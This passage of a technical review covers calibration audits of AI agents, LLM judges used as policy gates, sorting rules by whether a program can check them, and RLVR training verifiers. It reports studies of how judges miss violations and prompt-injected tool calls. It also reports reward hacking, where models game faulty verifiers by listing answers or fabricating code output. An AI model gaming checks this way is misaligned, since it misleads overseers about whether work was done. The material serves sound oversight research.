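An auditor can need fewer labels by choosing which cases to label. If most of the assistant's predictions are at 98% or 99%, a random sample will contain few at 70%. The auditor can instead spread some labels across the whole scale to find where the assistant is overconfident or underconfident, then use the rest to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. Once the auditor knows the direction of the gap in one part of the scale, chance errors there tend to cancel out.

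According to Wang, this reduces the error to about √(*ε*/*m*), regardless of *L*. Estimating the ECE to within *ε* would then take about as many labels as detecting a gap of that size. At an error rate of 1%, that would be 100 labels instead of 10,000, again ignoring constant factors. In a test on three language models with 2,000 chosen labels each, the error was between 0.008 and 0.009, although the estimated *L* ranged from 1.4 to 2.5.

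However, the proof wrongly assumes that the gap can be close to zero only over a narrow range of confidence because *L* limits how fast the gap changes. The gap could also stay small and nearly flat over the whole scale, in which case the auditor may never learn its direction. A different way of choosing cases might still achieve the rate.

Wang also claims that the number of labels an audit needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in a pipeline. If each step can double the steepness of the gap, ten steps can multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the number of labels grows in proportion. But this calculation uses the largest possible *L* for the pipeline, so the number of labels grows by at most a factor of 1,024. Wang acknowledges that some steps reduce *L*. Others, such as a database search, can make it infinite, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different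 result. In the one real pipeline tested, which had two models, the estimated *L* was about twice that of a single model.

### Audits without true outcomes

Suppose the assistant's log contains 1,000 invoices, all marked "95% sure this is genuine". If 950 are genuine, the assistant is perfectly calibrated. If all are forged, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy is 0.95. The log is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the gap based only on the log must be wrong by at least 0.475 in one of them. Asking the assistant to recheck its work doesn't help if its answers would be the same in both cases.

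Wang uses an argument of this kind to claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, and extends the claim to any other model that acts as a judge without true labels. The argument is sound for the worst case, where two situations look identical to the judge, but the conclusion is too strong because a judge with independent knowledge can often tell such situations apart. If the assistant says that 17 × 24 = 418, a judge that can multiply can detect the error. If the judge can check with the bank who owns an account, it will get different replies for real and forged invoices.

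Such a judge supplies labels, although some of them will be wrong. Let *a* be the assistant's true accuracy, *f* the judge's false-alarm rate (right answers rejected) and *m* now its miss rate (wrong answers accepted). The accuracy that the judge reports is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*m*.

Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. If the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the measured accuracy will be 86.5%, and a perfectly calibrated assistant will look overconfident. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant can instead hide overconfidence. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its wrong answers and rejects 2% of its right ones. The measured accuracy will be 92.6%, which hides the 20-point gap between the assistant's confidence and its true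 accuracy.

The company can solve the formula for *a* if it knows both error rates, but it needs true outcomes to measure them. It therefore still needs some true outcomes, though fewer than it would without the judge.

### Gaps that change a decision

Gaps of the same size between stated confidence and accuracy can have very different costs. Suppose a company pays $20 to have a person review an invoice and would lose $1,000 by paying a forged one. It should skip the review only when it is more than 98% sure that the invoice is genuine. If the assistant's stated confidence is 99% but its accuracy is 95%, the company skips the review and loses $50 per invoice on average instead of spending $20. If the stated confidence is 80% and the accuracy is 84%, the gap is still 4 percentage points, but it costs the company nothing because it would review the invoice either way.

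Calibration decision loss, which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced in 2024, measures this kind of cost. Let *ℓ*(*p*, *y*) be the loss from acting on confidence *p* when the outcome is *y*, and let *κ* be a rule that replaces each stated confidence with another, such as 99% with 95%. The measure is the largest possible value of

E[*ℓ*(*p*, *y*) − *ℓ*(*κ*(*p*), *y*)],

over all replacement rules and all decisions, with losses on a common scale. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated agent, because nobody can improve on its stated confidence by replacing it.

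Up to constant factors, this loss is between the square of the ECE and the ECE itself, so an ECE of 0.10 could mean a loss anywhere from around 0.01 to around 0.10. Because the two are so closely related, no finite sample is enough to estimate the loss if every replacement rule is allowed. A rule could pick out the predictions that happened to be wrong in the sample, and so appear to prevent losses that were due to chance.

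Gopalan and colleagues make the loss measurable by allowing only replacement rules that never reverse the order of two stated confidences. Any yes-or-no decision then depends on a single cutoff, and a moderate sample is enough to find the best one. Requiring the rules to be smooth does not help, because a smooth rule can still cross a cutoff many times by tiny amounts.

Wang assumes limits on how the agent's errors vary, which the company can't control, while Gopalan and colleagues limit how the company may adjust the agent's confidence. Their restriction seems more practical, since common correction methods already keep predictions in the same order. However, their measure ignores any benefit from reversing that order, which would help if the agent were right more often when it stated 80% confidence than when it stated 95%.

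*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) measures the calibration of a program at the point where it decides to stop a coding agent's run early. The program reads the beginning of the agent's trace, predicts whether the run will succeed or fail, and stops the run to save money once its confidence reaches 95%. The test used 4,989 traces from ten agents on 500 software repair tasks, and the predictions for each agent came from a version of the program that had not trained on that agent.

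Across all agents, after correcting for their different success rates, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure. The gap was larger for two agents: 0.138 for predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed and 0.111 for predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Both gaps persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold. GPT-5 mini's gap was larger without the correction. The program stopped 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs as successes with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% succeeded.

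A company that relied on the average would trust the program too much with GPT-5 mini. It also couldn't apply the same correction to a new agent in advance, because the correction uses that agent's true success rate. A second benchmark was inconclusive about the pattern because the program made no predictions of success for GPT-5 mini and only 45 predictions of failure for Opus, which was too few.

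### Confidence during a run

An agent can state its confidence in each step or in the success of the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues for estimating confidence in the run's success from all of its steps, including how the agent's uncertainty changes between them.

Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same toss lands heads. An agent that says 50% for each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two gives the run a 25% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, each step still has a 50% chance, but the run can never succeed.

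In general, if the steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The invoice assistant's errors would probably be positively correlated across steps, since a blurred scan makes both the amount and the account number harder to read. Lin and colleagues also found a positive correlation in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. For one model, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without an error.

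At each step in these tests, the agent also stated the chance that the whole run would succeed. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted 134 tasks several times each, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen's forecasts were too low in the first ten steps and too high in the last ten, so averaging over all steps hid part of the error. Successful runs tended to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit were about to fail. An agent that doesn't lower its forecast as the steps run out will become overconfident even if its first forecast was right.

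The table compares Llama's forecasts with the same forecasts after a correction that preserves their order, and with a simple formula that uses only the number of steps that have passed.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Llama | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama's, corrected | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| From the step count alone | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

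Llama tended to be more confident in runs that later failed. The correction couldn't reverse the order of its forecasts, so it replaced nearly all of them with the overall success rate of 11%. The resulting forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which run to stop. They would still rank first in a comparison based only on calibration error.

The step count also beat Qwen's forecasts on all three measures, but the result was less clear on a question-answering task with much shorter runs. Models were overconfident late in the run in all four combinations of model and task the team tested, including one with a frontier model. The long runs all came from small models, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger agents.

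### Sets with a guaranteed hit rate

*Conformal prediction*, a method associated with the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, returns a set of possible answers without relying on stated confidence. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose the invoice assistant assigns each invoice to an expense account and gives every account a probability. The company wants 90% coverage and has 99 past invoices for which it knows the right account. It then follows three steps:

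1. For each past invoice, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right account. A high score means the right answer surprised the assistant.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
3. For a new invoice, it lists every account with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

If the assistant gives "travel" 50%, "training" 35% and "office supplies" 15%, the set contains the first two. The guarantee holds because, if the new invoice is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all the scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With *n* past cases and a permitted failure rate *α*, the company uses the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

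The argument holds even if the assistant is poorly calibrated or simply bad. A poor assistant will produce long lists, which are less useful but still contain the right account often enough. The argument does assume *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new supplier with unusual invoices can break this assumption, and so can a fraudster who has studied the assistant.

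The guarantee is also an average over all invoices. If 90% of them are domestic and the sets cover 95% of those, the sets can cover as few as 45% of the foreign ones and still reach 90% overall. If the company needs a guarantee for foreign invoices specifically, it needs a separate sample of them with known answers.

Lin and colleagues point out that the steps of an agent's run aren't exchangeable, because each step depends on what came before. A company can treat each complete run as one case, as long as past and future tasks are similar. The resulting guarantee covers the final answer but not any particular step, so a gate can't use it to decide whether to allow the next payment.

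## Rules that need judgement, and how to tell which they are

A few lines of code can check the rule "Logs are kept for 24 months", but "The disclosure is adequate" needs a judge. Judges make mistakes, and so do the people and models that decide which rules need a judge.

The distinction is much older than AI. Lawyers separate rules from standards. With a rule, such as "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour", a legislature decides what is required before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides this when judging what someone did. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, argues that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they tend to be the better choice when the same situation comes up often. In 1973 Herbert Simon drew a similar line between well-structured problems, where a machine could check a proposed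 solution with a definite test, and ill-structured ones, where it couldn't.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, traces the problem for AI agents back to these ideas and points out that a rule can need judgement even when the judgement is easy. Almost anyone would agree that "Terms may apply" does not adequately disclose a conflict of interest, but reaching that verdict still takes interpretation.

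### Misses and false alarms

Most judges produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which a gate blocks the action. For example, a judge might rate how likely each of the invoice assistant's emails is to contain an inadequate disclosure.

| Judge's score | Share of inadequate disclosures | Share of adequate disclosures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
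| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of the inadequate disclosures and holds up 5% of the adequate ones. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% of the inadequate disclosures but holds up 20% of the adequate ones. Blocking a random share of the medium scores gives rates in between, and the gate has to block every email to catch every inadequate disclosure.

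The gate should block high scores first, then medium ones, then low ones, until the miss rate is low enough. Blocking high scores catches 14 percentage points of violations for each point of false alarms, compared with 1.7 for medium scores and 0.06 for low ones. No other use of these scores gives a lower false-alarm rate at the same miss rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates. The information available to the judges determines a frontier, the lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate. No combination of judges using only that information can get below it.

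More information can lower the frontier if the judge can use it. Ray paired each of 123 tool calls with an identical copy. The only difference was whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%.

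Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. The judges' AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random attacker's goal above a random harmless instruction, ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. Ray then used a form of conformal prediction to set thresholds that would guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, but for all 23 judges the threshold blocked everything.

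This result is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because each threshold came from only 17 or 18 known violations. The method needs at least 19 to guarantee that a judge misses no more than 5% of violations, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. The 10% limit is more informative. At that limit, Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

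### How errors add up

A judge that is right 99.9% of the time per step sounds reliable. Over 100 independent steps, the chance that it is right throughout is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. For a judge that is right 99% of the time, the chance is only 37%.

If a judge makes 100 judgements per run, each with a 0.1% chance of error, we can expect at least 90% of runs to be free of errors, because the risks can't add up to more than 10%. A judge's errors are often related, and if they cluster in a few difficult runs, the figure could be as high as 99.9%.

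Misses and false alarms accumulate at different rates because violations are usually rare. Let *q* be the share of actions that break a rule, *β* the judge's miss rate and *H* the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one missed violation is

1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*.

If 2% of the invoice assistant's actions break a rule and the judge misses 5% of those, this is about 10% over 100 actions. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm in the same run is about 86%. (The formula ignores the fact that blocking one action can change what the agent proposes next.)

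### What current judges miss

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 customer-service conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of the 120, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify, and in 55 it did everything right. The table shows how several evaluators handled these two groups.

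| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

The policy made little difference to the small model, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that the model marked most of the correct conversations as failures. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice in 98% of all the conversations, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

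The program did best because it was given part of the answer key, which showed whether each task called for a change to the database. It then checked whether one had happened. Im suggests that companies could record whether each type of request calls for a change. That would work for requests that never do, but the airline's policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, so someone would still have to decide each case.

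Judging overall policy compliance was harder still. Always answering "compliant" would match the human labels in an estimated 69% of conversations. Neither the program, nor GPT-4.1 mini with or without the policy, nor the benchmark's own scoring matched them more often.

Because a constant answer can score so well, many studies report *Cohen's κ*, which corrects for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

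If two raters each call 80% of cases compliant at random, they will agree on 68% of cases. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Three studies measured agreement (κ) among people and between people and a judge. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used 208 possible violations of four rules for a flight-booking agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used 30 agent runs from the ClawsBench benchmark, and its judge was a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used 90 responses to users and a list of undesirable behaviours.

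| Study | κ between people | κ between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Within 0.05 of the judge's | 0.71 |

The judge in the flight-booking study raised 121 false alarms and missed only 4 violations. One rule required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, and every alarm the judge raised about it was false. The committee instead missed four of the five violations that people had found, though five is too few to estimate a miss rate. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* had the narrower task of deciding whether one response was an example of one named behaviour.

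*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar contrast for coding agents. Judges agreed strongly with people on concrete checks, such as those for file reading and excessive resource use. They struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking all its actions through a long log.

A correct verdict is also useless if nothing acts on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its quality gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed in one batch of conversations, and none of 23 defects in a larger batch. The judge had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand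 voice". The gate did not use these scores and was triggered only by technical failures and a few fixed tests.

### PolicyGuard

A judge may do better if it answers a narrow question when the answer matters. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) has a judge check every tool call that would change a record before it runs. The judge receives the proposed call, the conversation so far, the full policy and a checklist for that tool. One item for flight bookings is that the agent has offered travel insurance and the customer has said yes or no. The judge marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with instructions for what the agent should do next.

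The judge needs the conversation because the call alone often doesn't contain the relevant facts. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy as needing information from outside the call. In their list, ten of these depend only on the result of an earlier look-up, such as whether the reservation is in basic economy, and a program with access to the records could check most of the ten without a judge. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the agent and the customer said.

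The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials, and the same share for the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the request. In each row, the same model served as agent and judge.

| Model | All tasks, no judge | All tasks, PolicyGuard | Refusals, no judge | Refusals, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
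| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from refusals. On the 26 tasks that required a change, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, from 13 successes to 15. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, its overall score rose by 4 points instead of 12, which suggests that a separate judge helps even if it is the same model.

In an experiment with a simpler version, which had the policy but no checklist, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26% of runs that required a change when the conversation was included. Without the conversation, GPT-5.4 failed all 104 of these runs because the judge couldn't determine whether the customer had agreed to anything.

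PolicyGuard is strict too, blocking between 37% and 58% of the proposed changes, depending on the model. But after a block, the agent can ask the missing question and try again. This may be why strictness does less harm with PolicyGuard than it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in Im's test, where the judge was given each conversation only after it had ended.

The benefit was much smaller outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard added one success in 114 retail tasks and one in 114 telecom tasks. It was also slightly worse at refusing requests when someone tried to deceive it. For example, its refusal score fell from 100% to 88% when users falsely claimed a supervisor had approved their request.

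A model wrote the checklist, so it could contain mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy and found that it covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. It also listed three free bags for some passengers instead of four. The judge still had the original policy, which limits the damage from such mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the judge will notice them.

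### Asking models to sort the rules

Judges cost more than programs, so a company would rather use them only where necessary. Someone must decide which predicates need a judge, and a language model is the obvious candidate. Rhodes tested this by having Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each label 832 predicates as either "decidable" or "judgment". Rhodes uses "decidable" to mean procedurally checkable, not decidable in the sense of computability theory.

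The models agreed almost perfectly (κ between 0.92 and 0.99) on clear cases, which came from a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify and another of open-ended questions for chatbots. They agreed much less (κ between 0.20 and 0.50) on 231 predicates from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States.

A model deciding which rules need judgement can err in two directions. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, while checking the deadline only requires comparing dates. A model is *over-claiming* if it says a program can check materiality. The firm might then use a program that approves any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and certify compliance that nobody assessed. A model is *under-claiming* if it sends the deadline check to a judge.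 This wastes money but is easier to notice, since the firm can count the calls it pays for.

The table shows how often each model over-claimed on predicates that need judgement and under-claimed on checkable ones. The last column covers the rules of a deployed credit agent.

| Model | Over-claims, regulations | Under-claims, regulations | Over-claims, agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
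| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a company can't just pick the model that did best on other kinds of rules. Requiring all four models to agree works well when their errors differ. On regulations, 97% of the predicates that all four called checkable were checkable. On the agent's rules, the models made the same mistake. All four called 41 of the 73 predicates checkable, and seven of those were not.

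Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules misled the models because the rules sound mechanical. One rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The field name makes consent sound like something a program can look up, but whether the customer gave explicit consent depends on the conversation.

The low κ on regulations is partly due to the models' different thresholds for labelling a predicate checkable, rather than disagreement about which predicates are easier to check. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 predicates checkable, and Llama labelled 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41.

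More detailed instructions reduced the disagreement without reliably improving the answers. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of EU AI Act predicates on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But where the models newly agreed on regulations, they were right only 58% of the time, while always answering "checkable" would have been right for 75% of the same predicates. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models were right in 76% of the cases where they newly agreed. Disagreement on the credit agent's rules stayed at 33%.

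### Why agreement with a judge is a poor test

A company could have a model write the check and then compare the check's results with a judge's verdicts, instead of trusting the model's label. If the results and verdicts always agree, it may seem safe to replace the judge with the check.

Agreement between a program and a judge shows only that the program can imitate the judge. Suppose a careless judge calls a disclosure adequate whenever it contains the word "conflict". A program that searches for the word will match this judge every time, but the rule still needs judgement, and both will pass a disclosure that says "There is no conflict" when there is one.

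Rhodes tried this test on 173 predicates from the EU AI Act. The test accepted 43, and 79% of those were checkable. For 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a program that always gave that verdict would have passed. All 16 were checkable. Only 67% of the other 27 were checkable, compared with 62% of all the predicates on which the judge's verdict varied. The test was barely better than choosing at random from that group.

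Rhodes also sorted the predicates into bands by how well the check matched the judge on the first set of cases. From the lowest band to the highest, agreement on new cases rose from 30% to 77%. Rhodes says the share of checkable predicates did not change across the bands. The reported shares go from 56% to 79%, but they don't rise steadily, so agreement is at best a weak sign that a rule is checkable.

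### COVER

Rhodes's alternative, COVER, uses the models' agreement only to decide which predicates to try first. A model then writes a check for each predicate. The check has named slots, such as the amount of a payment, and a rule that computes a verdict from them. A model fills the slots from the agent's record, and ordinary code applies the rule. The check must pass four gates before it can replace the judge.

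| Gate | What the check must do | Example of a check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Compute something from its slots | One slot is `disclosure_is_adequate`, and the check returns its value |
| Groundedness | Read facts from attested fields | The only evidence of consent is a field that the agent fills in |
| Sensitivity | Give a different verdict for some change to a slot | The check passes every payment whatever the amount |
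| Invariance | Give the same verdict when fixed templates reword the record | The verdict changes when a neutral heading precedes the same facts |

The structure gate catches checks that only move the judge's decision into a slot. The sensitivity and invariance gates test the check by changing its inputs, so they don't need another model to evaluate it. If a field is missing or the check crashes, COVER sends the predicate to a judge.

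The groundedness gate matters most for rules like the one on consent. The agent itself writes `customer_consent_logged`, so a check that reads this field confirms only that the agent reported that it complied. COVER therefore rejects the check even if all four models classified the predicate as checkable. A consent button that only the customer can press would provide an attested field, both for this rule and for Agent-C's confirmations.

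Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates using 36 artificial records. "Wrongly accepted" means that the method classified a predicate as checkable when the predicate needs judgement.

| Method | Predicates accepted | Wrongly accepted | Precision | Judge calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% | 56.2% |
| COVER | 20 | 3 | 85.0% | 27.4% |

COVER made fewer mistakes mainly because it accepted fewer predicates. It missed Rhodes's target, which was to be more precise than the models' agreement while removing a similar share of judge calls. With only 20 predicates, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from about 64% to 95%, which includes 67%, the share of checkable predicates in the whole set. The test therefore doesn't establish that COVER beats random selection.

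One weakness is that a slot can contain a judgement without failing any gate. Filling the slot `agent_gave_restructuring_advice`, for example, requires someone to decide what counts as advice, even though the check that uses it looks mechanical. Rhodes tried to detect such slots by having the model fill each one five times, on the theory that judgements would vary more than facts, but the method separated the two no better than chance. A check can also cover only part of its rule. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the check tested only one of them.

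### Limits of the experiments

The over-claiming rates for the credit agent are based on 24 predicates that need judgement. In the original rule set, 20 of these were to be graded by both code and judgement, and Rhodes counted them as judgement. If they count as checkable instead, only four judgement predicates remain. GPT-4o then over-claims on three of the four and Claude Opus on one, so their order stays the same, but four cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

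A language model also assigned the "true" labels for the regulations. As a check, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. The models again agreed only moderately with that person, with κ between 0.34 and 0.48. This time they all tended to under-claim, possibly because these were whole rules, which a fixed procedure can rarely settle.

Most of the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Rhodes added one model trained to reason before answering, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and it over-claimed on 92% of the credit agent's judgement predicates. This shows that reasoning before answering does not by itself prevent over-claiming, but this may not hold for much stronger models.

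Rhodes presents the sorting as a decision that must be made again for every action an agent takes. But if, as Rhodes also argues, whether a rule can be checked depends on the rule and not on the case, a company needs to sort each predicate only once and can ask a lawyer about the doubtful ones. That is realistic for a payment policy, but much harder for a firm that has to follow thousands of frequently changing regulations.

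### Ambiguity for people

The models may disagree because the rules are ambiguous, in which case people would disagree too. Rhodes replies that ambiguity should make models hedge, but these models confidently gave opposite answers. This reply is weak because the instructions forbade hedging, so a model that was almost evenly divided still had to choose one label.

Rhodes's better evidence comes from rewording predicates with a fixed template that kept their meaning. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier label 44% of the time for disputed predicates and 7% for clear ones, and Claude Opus did so 33% and 5% of the time. But Claude Sonnet and Llama were at most slightly less stable on disputed predicates than on clear ones. A person who found a rule ambiguous might also change their answer when the wording changed.

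How much people agree depends heavily on the rule. In the flight-booking study, the two annotators disagreed on one case out of 208, so ambiguity can't explain the judge's 121 false alarms. Both annotators co-wrote the study, though, and may have understood the rules in the same way. In Im's study, the two annotators at first agreed on policy compliance in 65% of conversations. After they met and narrowed the question to whether the final result complied, agreement rose to 74%, but κ was still only 0.31.

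Psychiatrists have had the same difficulty. They replaced loose descriptions of mental disorders with detailed written criteria so that different doctors would reach the same diagnosis. In trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of diagnoses, agreement between doctors (κ) was still between 0.20 and 0.39 for six disorders and below 0.20 for three.

Rhodes concedes that some disputed predicates have no true type. In those cases, a model's confident label is no more informative than a coin toss, and a better model would not help. A company can settle the matter for its own policy by replacing "adequate" with a definite requirement, such as including an approved paragraph. It can't do that with a regulator's rule, because finding the paragraph shows only that the company met its own definition of "adequate".

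## Using checks to train models

Developers use checks to train models as well as to test and restrain them. A program can easily score millions of answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Constraints that are easy to check automatically therefore shape the model directly, but others may have no influence at all.

### How a check becomes a reward

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to a question, a program called the *verifier* gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier may compare an answer with a key, run tests on code, or check a proof in Lean.

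Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain how this works in GRPO, a common training algorithm. An answer with reward *r* gets the *advantage*

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to the same question. Suppose the invoice assistant adds up one invoice eight times and gets the total right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers like the first kind more likely and answers like the second kind less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that invoice.

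The reward covers only what the verifier checks. If it checks only the final total, reasoning with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as valid reasoning. If a constraint needs judgement, such as the one on adequate disclosure, the developer can leave it out of the reward or have a model score it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring with written criteria, says no program can verify correctness for the vast majority of real tasks.

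### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually because the verifier had failed to handle their language, formatting or notation. In another, an attacker was able to pass the tests with a patch known to be wrong on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

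Random errors mostly slow training down. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *m* and rejects a right one with probability *f*, right answers earn 1 − *f* on average and wrong ones earn *m*. The difference is

1 − *f* − *m*.

With both rates at 20%, right answers still earn 0.6 more than wrong ones, so training still favours them, but less strongly. In one experiment in the survey, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Other models are more sensitive to flipped rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

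Verifier errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of long decimals, using a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the chosen word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, and when it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model can begin with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to use the word "python", the models wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, so training rewarded a habit that produces wrong answers.

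The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the models would do after it. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting only wrong answers on one side of the right one halved the range and lowered the initial error rate, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. By contrast, a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

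The researchers had planted these errors. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem with a verifier that had a natural gap. In their puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains and must find a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only that the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound). GPT-5-mini did this in none of its answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

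Renaming the trains exposes a model that has only listed their names, because only a real rule still works afterwards. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a model, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the renaming check. In the first copy, a gap opened between its scores before and after renaming, and it kept widening. In the second, the gap stayed near zero.

A faulty verifier doesn't always do measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 tasks with about three tests each, and a second copy on the same tasks with about 100 different tests each. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the extra programs they accepted had real bugs. Yet on new tasks the two copies differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The wrong programs were mostly real attempts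 at the task, of a kind the model already wrote before training. They did not become more common, so there was apparently no single trick to learn. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and a stronger model might find one.

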